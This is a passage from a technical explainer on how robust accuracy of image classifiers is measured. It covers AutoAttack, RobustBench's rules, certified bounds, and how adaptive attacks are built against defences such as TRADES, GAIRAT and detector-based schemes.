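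On ordinary adversarially trained networks, AutoAttack's four attacks together give almost the same accuracy as targeted APGD alone. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for example, had 44.28% accuracy under targeted APGD and 44.04% under all four. The other three attacks are included mostly in case a model is unusual.

The table compares the attacks only with one another, so it can't show when all four do badly on a model. They did badly on the defence by Xiao and colleagues, which had an accuracy of 18.50% under the full AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues reduced this to 7.40% by giving Square Attack 30 random starts instead of one.

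### RobustBench and its entry rules

Before RobustBench, a website called RobustML collected developers' claims about their defences and relied on outsiders to attack the defences. Croce and colleagues thought too few outsiders did, so for RobustBench they chose one standard attack to run on every model.

The maintainers run AutoAttack themselves on the trained network that developers submit. Developers who don't submit one can get a temporary entry, which the leaderboard marks as unverified. The maintainers use the same ε for every model on a given leaderboard, and the same 5,000 images for all ImageNet models. The results are also repeatable. When Croce and colleagues evaluated four models with four random seeds each, the standard deviation of the robust accuracy was below 0.02 points for every model.

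RobustBench accepts only models that meet three conditions:

1. **The gradients are generally non-zero.** This excludes models that round their inputs, for example. Croce and colleagues consider attacks without gradients weaker, and the right smooth substitute for the rounding depends on the defence.
2. **The model makes no random choices.** Randomness makes the gradients noisy, and averaging them isn't always enough to fix this. The same image may also get different labels on different runs, so robust accuracy itself needs a new definition.
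3. **The model doesn't run an optimisation loop when it classifies an image.** Some defences search for a cleaned-up version of each image before labelling it. Computing gradients through such a search is very difficult or extremely expensive, and attacks on these defences usually need several losses designed by hand.

These rules exclude the kinds of defence on which AutoAttack is least reliable. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the rules could discourage research on such defences. They preferred reliable figures to a leaderboard that accepts every defence, but said they would relax the rules if someone found a standard test for the excluded kinds.

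So AutoAttack's good record on RobustBench comes from models that the benchmark's maintainers selected partly because AutoAttack suits them. That record is not evidence that an AutoAttack figure can be trusted for a randomised defence, or for one that cleans up its inputs.

The first rule is also hard to apply just by looking at a model's design. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found strong gradient masking in fully differentiable networks, with no rounding or image compression to explain it.

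### The figure's present status

Recent papers mostly take AutoAttack for granted. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, call it "the community-standard ensemble attack" and use it to measure all the robust accuracies they report. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference benchmark.

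*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, diverse set of attacks and automatic checks for convergence. The first two reasons are sound, but the third is doubtful because APGD monitors its progress only to decide when to halve its step size. It never tests whether a longer run would make the model misclassify more images.

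On 2 April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at ε = 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an ordinary accuracy of 93.68%. The model came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The network of Mądry and colleagues ranked 79th, still with a robust accuracy of 44.04%.

The second-placed model, MeanSparse, adds one extra operation to the top model. It had a higher AutoAttack figure, 75.28%, but an attack that took account of the extra operation had reduced its accuracy to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks models by the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced. On CIFAR-100, the leading model on RobustBench on 3 April 2026 had 42.67% under AutoAttack. A MeanSparse version of that model had 44.78% under AutoAttack but 42.25% under the better attack. On both datasets, MeanSparse's gain of roughly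 two points under AutoAttack disappeared under the better attack.

The leaderboard makes the figures comparable, but a higher figure doesn't necessarily mean a better training method. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their top model on 300 million synthetic images, and they found that robust accuracy rises with model size and the amount of training data. A method that scores 60% with a small network and no extra images may well be better than one that scores higher with a large network and millions of extra images.

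### Comparison with proofs

A certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, so it limits how far off AutoAttack's figure can be. Zhang and colleagues trained two networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, specifically so that robustness would be easy to prove. Both networks have a certified figure and an AutoAttack figure.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | AutoAttack | Gap |
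|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 98.38% | 93.32% | 93.96% | 0.64 points |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 44.73% | 32.24% | 32.64% | 0.40 points |

Each test set has 10,000 images, so AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at most 64 images on the first model and 40 on the second. It may have missed none, because an image without a certificate can still be robust. This comparison with certificates is the most direct evidence for AutoAttack's accuracy.

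The MNIST result also supports using several attacks. Targeted APGD alone gave a robust accuracy of 94.88% and APGD with cross-entropy gave 95.32%, up to two points above the certified figure. Square Attack alone gave 93.97%, almost the same as the full set of attacks.

But networks like these are a favourable case. A proof usually works by calculating limits on how far each logit could move under any allowed change to the image. On most networks these limits are much too wide, so the proof fails even on images that are robust. Training for provability favours narrow limits, which make the proof tighter. They also mean that the logits can't vary much within ε of an image, which probably makes adversarial examples easier for an attack to find.

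Croce and colleagues note that certificates often greatly underestimate the robustness of networks that weren't trained for them. On such a network, a large gap between the attack figure and the certified figure could come from a weak attack or a loose proof, and we can't tell which from the two figures alone. The CIFAR-10 model in the table is also a five-layer network that misclassifies more than half the test images without any attack, so it has little in common with the models at the top of the leaderboard.

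Attacks can overstate robust accuracy even on networks trained to make their robustness provable. For one such MNIST network, Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD's figure was almost ten percentage points too high at ε = 0.4. AutoAttack would probably have been more accurate there because it includes Square Attack, but the two close results in the table aren't enough to show how accurate it is in general.

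For adversarially trained networks, the best support for AutoAttack's figure is indirect. Mądry and colleagues invited outsiders to attack their CIFAR-10 network, and many have tried. When Croce and colleagues looked at the ranking of those attacks, the best was only 0.03 points ahead of the second, which was 0.04 points ahead of the third. Different people seem to have reached nearly the same limit, which makes a large undiscovered weakness less likely, although the attacks may all have missed the same one.

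### Are the changes too large and too easy to detect?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even a simple detector can recognise the images it produces. They trained networks without any defence and attacked them with AutoAttack and five other methods. Their detector applies a simple classifier to each image's spatial frequencies to decide whether the image has been tampered with. They scored each attack by multiplying its success rate by the share of its images that the detector missed.

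The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 for two versions of the detector.

| Attack | Success undetected, logistic regression | Success undetected, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Basic iterative method | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| AutoAttack | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepFool | 54.7% | 53.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack | 54.3% | 42.7% |

The detector caught FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method about as easily as AutoAttack, so the objection applies to ℓ∞ attacks that use all of ε and has little to do with AutoAttack's design. DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack search for the smallest change to an image that causes an error, and on an undefended network that change is tiny. An attack that uses all of an ε of 8/255 changes the image far more than it needs to. Lorenz and colleagues also tried smaller values of ε and still thought the changes too large,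 but they didn't test adversarially trained networks, which AutoAttack is meant for.

None of the attacks was designed to avoid the detector. A white-box attacker knows about any detector in a defence and can look for images that fool both it and the classifier. The experiment shows that AutoAttack's images are easy to recognise when the attacker ignores the detector, but it provides little evidence of how robust a defence with a detector would be.

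Their point about image size is stronger. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 pixels across, 11.0% of AutoAttack's attempts succeeded without the random forest detecting them, but at 64 pixels only 4.3% did. The figures for Carlini and Wagner's attack were 48.3% and 46.0%, a much smaller decline. Results on CIFAR-10's small images may not carry over to larger photographs. Croce and colleagues themselves warn that a good score on RobustBench doesn't guarantee safety in real use.

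Separate evidence suggests that 8/255 is slightly too large for CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the AutoAttack images that had fooled their best model. In a few cases the people also disagreed with the original label, because the attack had made a horse, for example, look like something else. From this small study, the researchers estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked images, so people would score only about 90% on the test.

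Unlike the others, this error makes robust accuracy too low. When an attack changes what an image actually shows, a model that gives the new answer is still marked wrong. A model at 74% is then about 16 points below human level, and 100% may be neither possible nor desirable. The ranking of models probably changes little, since they all face the same ε.

### Defences that fit the test

Anyone can download AutoAttack and run it as often as they like while developing a defence. A developer who tries twenty versions and keeps the one with the highest figure may be keeping the most robust version, or the one that happens to hamper APGD the most. The developer can't tell which from the figure, and may honestly believe that the defence works.

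Croce and Hein wanted AutoAttack to become "the minimal test for any new defense", and did not present it as the ultimate attack. A model that does badly on AutoAttack has certainly failed, but a good result was only meant to justify examining the model more closely. Papers that report AutoAttack as their final test of robustness are using it for more than Croce and Hein intended.

RobustBench acknowledges the danger of defences becoming too well adapted to AutoAttack. Its maintainers regard adaptive attacks as complementary and invite outsiders to submit them. They don't require adaptive attacks, because these take a lot of time and by definition can't be standardised.

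There are reasons not to exaggerate the danger. A defence that only masks its gradients still has to survive Square Attack, which doesn't use them. Most models near the top of the leaderboard are also ordinary networks with some form of adversarial training and no added component that would obviously obstruct an attack. The concern is greatest when the improvement comes from a new component in the model, as it did with MeanSparse.

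### Cost and shortened versions

Croce and colleagues took 11.8 hours to evaluate a medium-sized CIFAR-10 model under the ℓ∞ norm on one V100 graphics processor, and 15.1 hours to evaluate a similar model under the ℓ2 norm. That is practical for a final result but too slow for comparing dozens of models during development, and larger networks take longer.

Some researchers therefore run a reduced version of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a quarter of the test images, reduces the attacks from 100 steps to 40 and omits FAB. Using fewer steps and attacks can only raise the measured accuracy, while using fewer images adds random error in either direction. At a robust accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 images, 1 point with 2,500 and 1.6 points with the 1,024 used in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training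 data privacy*.

Omitting FAB is probably harmless on ordinary adversarially trained models, given what Melis and colleagues found. Comparisons within a paper can also be fair if it runs the same shortened test on every model. But figures from the shortened test shouldn't be presented as equivalent to RobustBench figures, particularly when the models differ by only a point or two.

During development, PGD with a better loss is an alternative to AutoAttack that takes less compute. Bartoldson and colleagues used 40 steps of PGD on the margin loss for most of their experiments, then ran AutoAttack on their final models. They say this PGD attack gives an accuracy about one point higher than AutoAttack does. This approach seems sensible as long as the models are all of the same ordinary kind, but the difference could be far more than a point on a model that masks its gradients.

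### AutoAttack's own warnings

When a gradient-free attack succeeds where gradient-based ones failed, an AutoAttack figure may be unreliable, as a PGD figure would be. Croce and colleagues saw this happen with the defence by Xiao and colleagues, where the gradient-free Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, so they added a warning to AutoAttack's code. The warning appears whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. RobustBench marks models that trigger it as potentially unreliable.

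The threshold is strict, which seems right for a warning that is easy to investigate. Several adversarially trained MNIST models would probably trigger it too, since Square Attack was usually the strongest of the four attacks on that dataset.

AutoAttack also warns the user when a model seems to break one of RobustBench's other entry rules, but a user can overlook these warnings. According to *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, it responds to a randomised defence with only an "easy-to-miss" message that recommends the rand version. All the attacks in that version use gradients, so a defence that combines randomness with gradient masking can defeat them all. Switching to the rand version would then produce another figure that is too high, and would leave out Square Attack, which can expose the problem.

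The lack of a warning is weak evidence that a figure is right. The Square Attack check compares AutoAttack's components with one another, so it gives no warning when all four miss the same adversarial examples. In April 2026, RobustBench did not mark MeanSparse's CIFAR-10 result as potentially unreliable, although a better attack had already lowered it by more than two points.

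## How is an attack built against a defence's own training objective?

Many defences change only the training loss and keep an ordinary network and the usual way of choosing a label. The new loss can reshape the logits until cross-entropy becomes a poor guide to the model's mistakes. An evaluator may still see no need for an adaptive attack, because standard attacks run on these defences without modification. The table gives CIFAR-10 results from Croce and Hein for five networks, at ε = 8/255 (0.031 for TRADES).

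| Training method | APGD, cross-entropy | Full AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 44.75% | 44.04% | 0.7 points |
| TRADES | 55.28% | 53.08% | 2.2 points |
| Feature scattering | 64.42% | 36.64% | 27.8 points |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.40% | 36.45% | 35.0 points |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 69.62% | 26.93% | 42.7 points |

The last three rows are the defences by Zhang and Wang, Zhang and Xu, and Wang and Zhang, whose published figures were well above those for plain adversarial training.

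### What these objectives do to the logits

Feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and bilateral training generate their training attacks in different ways, but all three use some form of label smoothing. In ordinary training, the target is a probability of 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Label smoothing moves some of that probability to the other classes. If the target is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of nine wrong classes, a network matches it exactly only when the nine wrong-class logits are equal and the true-class logit is about 4.5 higher.

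A network that learns to keep its wrong-class logits equal on every image also learns to keep them nearly constant when the image changes slightly, so their gradients with respect to the image are small. The gradient of the margin loss therefore comes almost entirely from the true-class logit. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) is named after this situation, in which one part of the loss dominates and points the attack in a bad direction.

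They illustrate it with a single-number input, x. The figures below are made up to fit their example. The input starts at x = 0, and the attacker may move it by up to 2 in either direction.

| x | True-class logit | Wrong-class logit | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3.5 | 4.0 | +0.5 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| +2 | 1.5 | 0.0 | −1.5 |

Suppose that near x = 0, a small move to the right lowers the true-class logit at a rate of 1.5 and the wrong-class logit at a rate of 0.5. The margin loss then rises to the right at a rate of 1, so PGD moves right and stops at +2, where the model is still correct. An attack that only raised the wrong-class logit would have moved left and found the adversarial example at −2.

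Ma and colleagues tested this on real networks by running 20 steps of PGD on each half of the margin loss separately. On a plain adversarially trained network, raising the highest wrong-class logit alone was weaker than using the full margin loss, as expected of an attack that uses less information. On networks trained with feature scattering, adversarial interpolation or bilateral training, it was stronger than the full loss. Cross-entropy did about as well on these networks as lowering the true-class logit alone. This fits the gradient of cross-entropy, which weights the wrong classes by their probabilities. When those probabilities are nearly equal, the attack pushes towards all the wrong classes at once, and the pushes partly cancel.

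Their margin decomposition attack uses this result. For the first 20 of its 100 steps, it either raises the highest wrong-class logit or lowers the true-class logit, alternating between restarts. The other 80 steps use the full margin loss. In each stage, the step size starts at 2ε and gradually shrinks to zero.

| Training method | PGD, cross-entropy | Margin decomposition | Margin loss, each wrong class | DLR loss, each wrong class | AutoAttack |
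|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 45.32% | 44.70% | 44.67% | 44.52% | 44.45% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 42.16% | 43.37% | 37.29% | 36.65% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 45.07% | 66.30% | 37.53% | 36.46% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20% | 39.39% | 57.51% | 38.55% | 36.61% |

The bilateral network here is a different released model from the one in the previous table. Margin decomposition is far better than ordinary PGD on the three unusual networks. Trying every wrong class with the margin loss and small fixed steps still left 66.30% accuracy on adversarial interpolation, so targeting alone isn't enough. The targeted DLR attack, which also starts with steps of 2ε, did much better. Step size seems to matter a lot on these models. When Croce and Hein ran fixed-step PGD on their bilateral network with the untargeted DLR loss, accuracy was 54.84%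 with steps of ε/10 and 35.15% with steps of 2ε.

AutoAttack already handles imbalanced gradients fairly well. Ma and colleagues combined their attack and a targeted version of it with two of AutoAttack's components. Across 17 models, this ensemble improved on AutoAttack by at most 0.40 points, and it was slightly worse on adversarial interpolation.

To check that label smoothing was responsible, they trained networks with and without it. Smoothing raised an ordinary network's accuracy under PGD from 0% to 10.86%, and an adversarially trained network's from 45.32% to 51.15%. Under the margin decomposition attack, the ordinary network stayed at 0% and the adversarially trained one fell from 44.70% to 44.54%, so the apparent gains were false. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) partly disagrees, reporting that heavy label smoothing doesn't mask gradients when combined with iterative adversarial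 training. It also reports that smoothing can reduce robustness, which fell from 52.8% to 51.9% for TRADES. Neither result suggests that label smoothing makes a network more robust, but the two papers disagree about whether PGD is enough to show this.

Max-margin adversarial training also led to an overestimate of robust accuracy, though a much smaller one than label smoothing did. It pushes the nearest decision boundary away from each image, which tends to leave all the wrong classes equally far away. Ma and colleagues think this affects the logits much as label smoothing does.

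### Why the usual warning signs can be missing

Imbalanced gradients are hard to notice because they don't stop the attack from making progress. Ma and colleagues applied the standard checks for masked gradients to four affected defences, and all four passed. PGD beat the single-step attack FGSM, and an attack with no effective limit on ε always succeeded. The gradient-free attack SPSA did slightly worse than PGD. The researchers also drew 100,000 random points around each of 1,000 images on which PGD had failed, and none of the points fooled the models.

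Giving PGD more computing time didn't help much. Against the adversarial interpolation defence, PGD with 400 steps and 100 random starts reduced accuracy only from 72.48% to 70.70%, while margin decomposition reduced it to 45.07%. Adding momentum to the attack made it weaker on three of the four defences, probably because momentum carries the attack further in the same wrong direction.

A better gradient-free attack would have revealed signs of gradient masking. In Croce and Hein's results, Square Attack alone lowered accuracy more than APGD with cross-entropy on all three defences: 59.12% against 64.42% for feature scattering, 66.88% against 71.40% for adversarial interpolation, and 66.77% against 69.62% for bilateral training. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) also found such signs in feature scattering and adversarial interpolation. The checks are sound, but the result of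 the gradient-free check depends on which attack the evaluator chooses.

### TRADES and its KL term

TRADES is one of the most common variants of adversarial training. Write p(x) for the list of class probabilities that the network gives to image x. TRADES trains the network to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\text{CE}\big(p(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

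The KL divergence measures how far one list of probabilities is from another:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The cross-entropy term rewards correct answers on clean images. The KL term penalises predictions that change under attack, and it is zero when the predicted probabilities for the clean and attacked images are identical. A larger β puts more weight on keeping predictions stable.

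This resembles logit pairing, whose apparent robustness mostly disappeared under longer attacks. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that TRADES sometimes fails similarly. They trained the same network on CIFAR-100 with the same settings (β = 3, batches of 256 images) and changed only the random seed. The table shows two of the runs.

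| Training run | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

Someone choosing between these networks by PGD accuracy would pick the unstable one, which has about half the robust accuracy of the other.

Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its PGD-10 accuracy was at least 8 points above its Square Attack accuracy. With β = 3, this happened in all ten runs with batches of 128 images, seven of ten with batches of 256, and none of ten with batches of 512. With β = 1, it happened in every CIFAR-100 run, and with β = 6, in one of thirty runs across the three batch sizes. Instability was much rarer on CIFAR-10, where one of six runs was unstable at β = 1 and none were at β = 3 or β = 6.

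They traced the problem to the KL term. In an unstable run, the KL term's gradient jumped in size at the same moments as the gradient of the whole training loss, while the gradient of the cross-entropy term stayed steady. They also tracked the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which estimates how much further the loss could rise within ε of the original image if the loss were linear around the point where PGD stopped. A value near zero means that PGD has converged. In unstable runs, FOSC rose sharply, although PGD accuracy barely moved.

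Their repair adds random noise to the first ten batches of training images after any pass in which this number gets too high. In a comparison over several seeds, average AutoAttack accuracy rose from 12.92% to 19.99% in the runs that had been unstable, close to the 20.09% of regular runs. Some unstable runs also recovered by themselves.

This doesn't mean that published TRADES results are generally wrong. *Guidance Through Surrogate* finds no masking in standard TRADES models, and the network Croce and Hein tested shows a gap of only 2.2 points. It is still safest to run AutoAttack on each TRADES network, because another network trained with the same recipe may have behaved differently.

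An evaluator could also use the KL term as the attack loss, since the training code already maximises it. This works best when the model is confident and correct on the clean image. If the true class has a probability of exactly 1 there, every other term in the sum disappears and the KL divergence equals the cross-entropy loss. The KL attack is then the same as a cross-entropy attack, apart from the starting point. KL is at its minimum of zero on the clean image, so its gradient there is also zero and the attack has to start from a different point.

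When the model is unsure, maximising KL divergence can move the attack away from a misclassification. Suppose three classes have clean probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the first class is correct.

| Probabilities after the attack | KL divergence | Cross-entropy | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.37 | 0.02 | Right |
| 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.92 | Wrong |

The KL divergence is much higher for the image that has made the model surer of the correct answer, because KL measures any change in the model's output, including an improvement. Something like this may have happened in Li and colleagues' unstable run, where the network was sometimes more accurate on KL-attacked training images than on clean ones. They interpret this as overfitting to the attack. A model trained with TRADES still predicts the class with the highest logit, so a margin or DLR loss is a better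 final test than KL.

### GAIRAT and the scale of the logits

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), or GAIRAT, gives some training images more influence than others. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega(x_i,y_i)\,L(\theta,\tilde{x}_i,y_i)$$

where x̃ᵢ is the attacked version of image i and ω is its weight. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) explains that the weight depends on how many steps PGD needs to fool the model on that image. Images that fall quickly get large weights and well-protected images get small ones, with an average weight of 1.

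Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, multiplied the network's logits by a positive constant before computing the PGD loss. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 55% to 44%. Multiplying the logits does not change the model's predictions, so the earlier evaluation had overstated its robustness by at least 11 points.

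Earlier cases required dividing the logits because they were so large that the gradient vanished. Logits that are too close together cause a different problem. If the logits are (1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5) and the first class is correct, the strongest wrong class gets only 40% of the weight that the cross-entropy gradient gives to wrong classes. The rest goes to classes that are harder to reach. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the strongest wrong class's share to 91%. As the constant grows, cross-entropy acts more like the margin loss, until the gradient vanishes. This is probably why rescaling worked on GAIRAT, which gives well-protected images small weights in the training loss and so does less to separate their logits. The DLR loss avoids the search for a good constant.

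### From the decision rule to an attack loss

In all these cases, the attack used a loss that no longer matched the mistakes it was supposed to find. A better starting point is the decision rule, the computation by which the defended model turns its outputs into a label or a rejection. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences and described their reasoning for each, including attempts that failed. Their procedure comes down to roughly these steps:

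1. **Read the decision rule**, preferably in the code. Theory about why the defence should work can usually wait.
2. **Write a loss that is high exactly when the rule gives a wrong answer.** For a model that picks the highest logit, this is the margin loss.
3. **Check that the loss is consistent**, meaning that higher values always correspond to a stronger attack. Imagine an optimiser that always finds the highest possible value. If the model could still be right at that point, the loss needs to change.
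4. **Aim at each wrong class in turn** and keep any success.
5. **Optimise** with enough steps and several starts. If the gradients are poor, try a method that doesn't need them.
6. **Diagnose the failures.** If the loss rose a lot and the model is still right, the loss is at fault. If the loss hardly rose, the optimisation is.
7. **Repeat**, adding a new part to the attack only when it fixes a fault that a simpler attack has revealed.

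Cross-entropy fails a strict consistency check because it can be higher on an image the model classifies correctly than on one it misclassifies. It often works anyway, since a high enough cross-entropy guarantees an error. The attack can fail when it can't raise cross-entropy that far within ε and uses its limited changes on differences that don't affect the predicted class.

Targeted losses are often easier to write than untargeted ones because the goal stays fixed throughout the attack. For example, the goal might be to make the model answer *truck* and accept the image. If the goal is instead any wrong answer that the model also accepts, the target class can change partway through. Running a targeted attack once for each of CIFAR-10's nine wrong classes takes nine times as long as a single run.

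An inconsistent loss can still break a weak defence. One of the thirteen, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among three networks. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the networks' probabilities and ran PGD on the result, although they knew that the average and the vote can disagree. Accuracy fell to 1.5% at ε = 0.031, so they didn't need a better loss. If the attack had failed, the mismatch would have been the obvious thing to fix.

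### A defence based on distances

The Max-Mahalanobis centre defence, by Pang and colleagues, replaces cross-entropy in training with a distance. The network turns each image into a list of features g(x), and each class i has a fixed centre μᵢ in the same space. Tramèr and colleagues write the training loss as

$$L_{\text{MMC}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|g(x)-\mu_y\|_2$$

Training pulls the features of each image towards the centre of its true class. The decision rule is to choose the class with the nearest centre:

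$$f(x)=\arg\min_i\|g(x)-\mu_i\|_2$$

The network has no ordinary logits, so the original evaluation used the negative distances, zᵢ = −‖g(x) − μᵢ‖, in their place and applied softmax and cross-entropy to them. PGD on this loss reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 24%.

Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest of these logits was usually near 0 and the others near −200. A gap that large makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish. The pattern reminded them of defensive distillation, so they tried the same fix, dividing the logits by a large constant, and accuracy fell to 18%. Rescaling shouldn't help an attack that already works properly, so the drop suggested a problem with the original evaluation. Most of the remaining accuracy was still unexplained.

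Dividing the logits restores the gradient but helped the attack very little, possibly because the gradient then points towards too many classes. Division brings the logits closer together, so all nine wrong classes have similar probabilities and the cross-entropy gradient pushes the features towards nine class centres at once. The defence places these centres far apart, so no point is close to all nine.

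The better attack follows directly from the decision rule. For each wrong class i, Tramèr and colleagues used PGD to minimise

$$\|g(x')-\mu_i\|_2^2$$

where x′ is the altered image. This pulls the features to one wrong centre at a time, and it reduced accuracy to below 0.5% at ε = 0.031.

This loss is consistent where it matters most. Once the features are closer to μᵢ than half the distance between μᵢ and its nearest neighbouring centre, no other centre can be closer and the model must be wrong. Further away, the features could move towards μᵢ and still be nearer to the true centre. An exact version would compare the two distances:

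$$\|g(x')-\mu_y\|_2-\|g(x')-\mu_i\|_2$$

This is positive whenever the wrong centre is closer than the true one. It also equals zᵢ − z_y, the margin between the two logits, so an evaluator can get it from a standard attack without knowing anything about centres.

Croce and Hein's results confirm that this works. APGD with cross-entropy did worst on this defence, leaving 89.48% accuracy, while the targeted DLR attack left 0.00%. Even fixed-step PGD with the margin loss, using 100 steps of ε/4 and five starts, reduced accuracy to 0.54%. A general loss therefore did as well as the one designed for this defence. Reading the decision rule is still useful because it explains why cross-entropy fails and gives the evaluator a reason to believe the lower figure.

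Pang and colleagues also combined their loss with adversarial training. The resulting network had 57.07% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 43.48% under AutoAttack. It has real robustness, but APGD with cross-entropy still overestimates its robust accuracy by more than 13 points.

### A defence whose attack wasted effort

Asymmetrical adversarial training is a harder case because its developers, Yin and colleagues, had designed a sensible adaptive attack themselves. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defence to hold. The defence trains one detector for each class, and detector i gives a score hᵢ(x) for how much an image x looks like a real member of class i. Training raises the true class's score on clean images and lowers the other classes' scores on attacked images.

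The defence comes in two forms. The integrated classifier uses an ordinary network to choose a label, then rejects the image if the detector for that label gives a score below a threshold. The generative classifier uses only the detectors. It chooses the class with the highest detector score and rejects the image if that score is too low. An attack on either form has to produce a wrong label and get the image accepted. The figures below use a threshold that rejects 5% of clean images.

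Against the integrated classifier, Yin and colleagues first used the margin loss to make the ordinary network choose a wrong label. From then on, they maximised

$$\max_{i\neq y}h_i(x')$$

which is the highest score from any wrong class's detector. The decision rule, however, uses only the detector for the label that the network has chosen. Suppose the attack has turned a cat into a dog, the dog detector's score is −3, the truck detector's is 1, and the threshold is 2. The attack now raises the truck score, since that is the highest. It might reach 5 while the dog score stays at −3, and the defence would still reject the image.

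An obvious correction is to raise the score for whichever label the network currently gives. Tramèr and colleagues disliked this too, because the label may switch from dog to truck during the attack and waste the work done on the dog detector. They chose a target class t in advance instead:

$$L(x',t)=\begin{cases}z_t-\max_{i\neq t}z_i & \text{if this is below }\kappa\\[4pt] h_t(x') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

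Here the z's are the ordinary network's logits and κ is a small positive number. The attack first makes the network classify the input as t by a margin of κ, so that the next step doesn't immediately undo the error. It then stops raising the network's confidence, which the defence never checks, and targets only the detector for t. If the margin drops below κ, the attack goes back to raising it.

Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 PGD steps for each wrong class. Robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

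The developers' attack on the generative classifier also maximised the highest wrong-class score. This loss is inconsistent because it can rise without bringing the input closer to being misclassified. Suppose the true class scores 6 and the best wrong class scores 2. If the attack adds 5 to both, its loss rises from 2 to 7, but the true class still wins by 4. An attacker with no limit on ε could keep increasing this loss without causing an error. The corrected attack raises the target class's score relative to the highest other score until the target wins by κ, and only then raises the target's score alone to pass the threshold. This reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, which is lower than plain adversarial training achieves.

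Neither figure is close to zero, so a better attack might lower them further. Tramèr and colleagues thought a large drop was unlikely. Doubling the number of steps and using ten random starts lowered robust accuracy by only about one more point, the defence has no part that would obviously mask gradients, and the attack is simple enough that mistakes in it are unlikely. These are reasonable grounds for stopping, although the figures could still be too high.

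The defence's training also has a likely weakness. It trains the detectors of wrong classes to give low scores on attacked images, but never trains the true class's detector to keep its score high on them. Training all the detectors on attacked images might produce a more robust defence.

### Matching the logits of a clean image

Some detectors look for statistical oddities in the logits, which makes a direct loss awkward to write. *The Odds are Odd*, a defence by Roth and colleagues, assumes that random noise changes a model's output more on adversarial images than on clean ones. For the predicted class y and every other class i, it computes

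$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[z_i(x+\eta)-z_y(x+\eta)\big]}_{s_1}+\underbrace{z_y(x)-z_i(x)}_{s_2}$$

where η is random noise. It rejects the image if the total is above a threshold for any class. The term s₂ is the predicted class's lead without noise, and s₁ is minus its average lead with noise, so the total is the amount of lead that the noise removes.

The made-up figures below show why existing attacks were easy to catch.

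| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| From PGD | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| From an attack that seeks the smallest change | 0.1 | −6 | 6.1 |
| From PGD with gradients averaged over noise | 30 | 20 | 10 |

PGD keeps raising the loss after the model misclassifies the image, so it produces abnormally confident errors. An attack that minimises the change to the image stops at the decision boundary, and a little noise pushes the image back across it. Roth and colleagues had also tested PGD with gradients averaged over the noise, which makes the error more stable but leaves it too confident. They claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

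A successful attack needs an error that is about as confident, and about as stable under noise, as a correct answer on a clean image. Tramèr and colleagues didn't try to specify what that looks like. They picked a clean image x_t from another class and used PGD to copy its logits:

$$\min_{x'}\;\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

If the match is close, the classifier gives x′ the label of x_t, with normal confidence because x_t is a real image. This attack fooled the classifier every time. The detector caught 17% of the images when it used one kind of noise, and 10% when it combined ten kinds.

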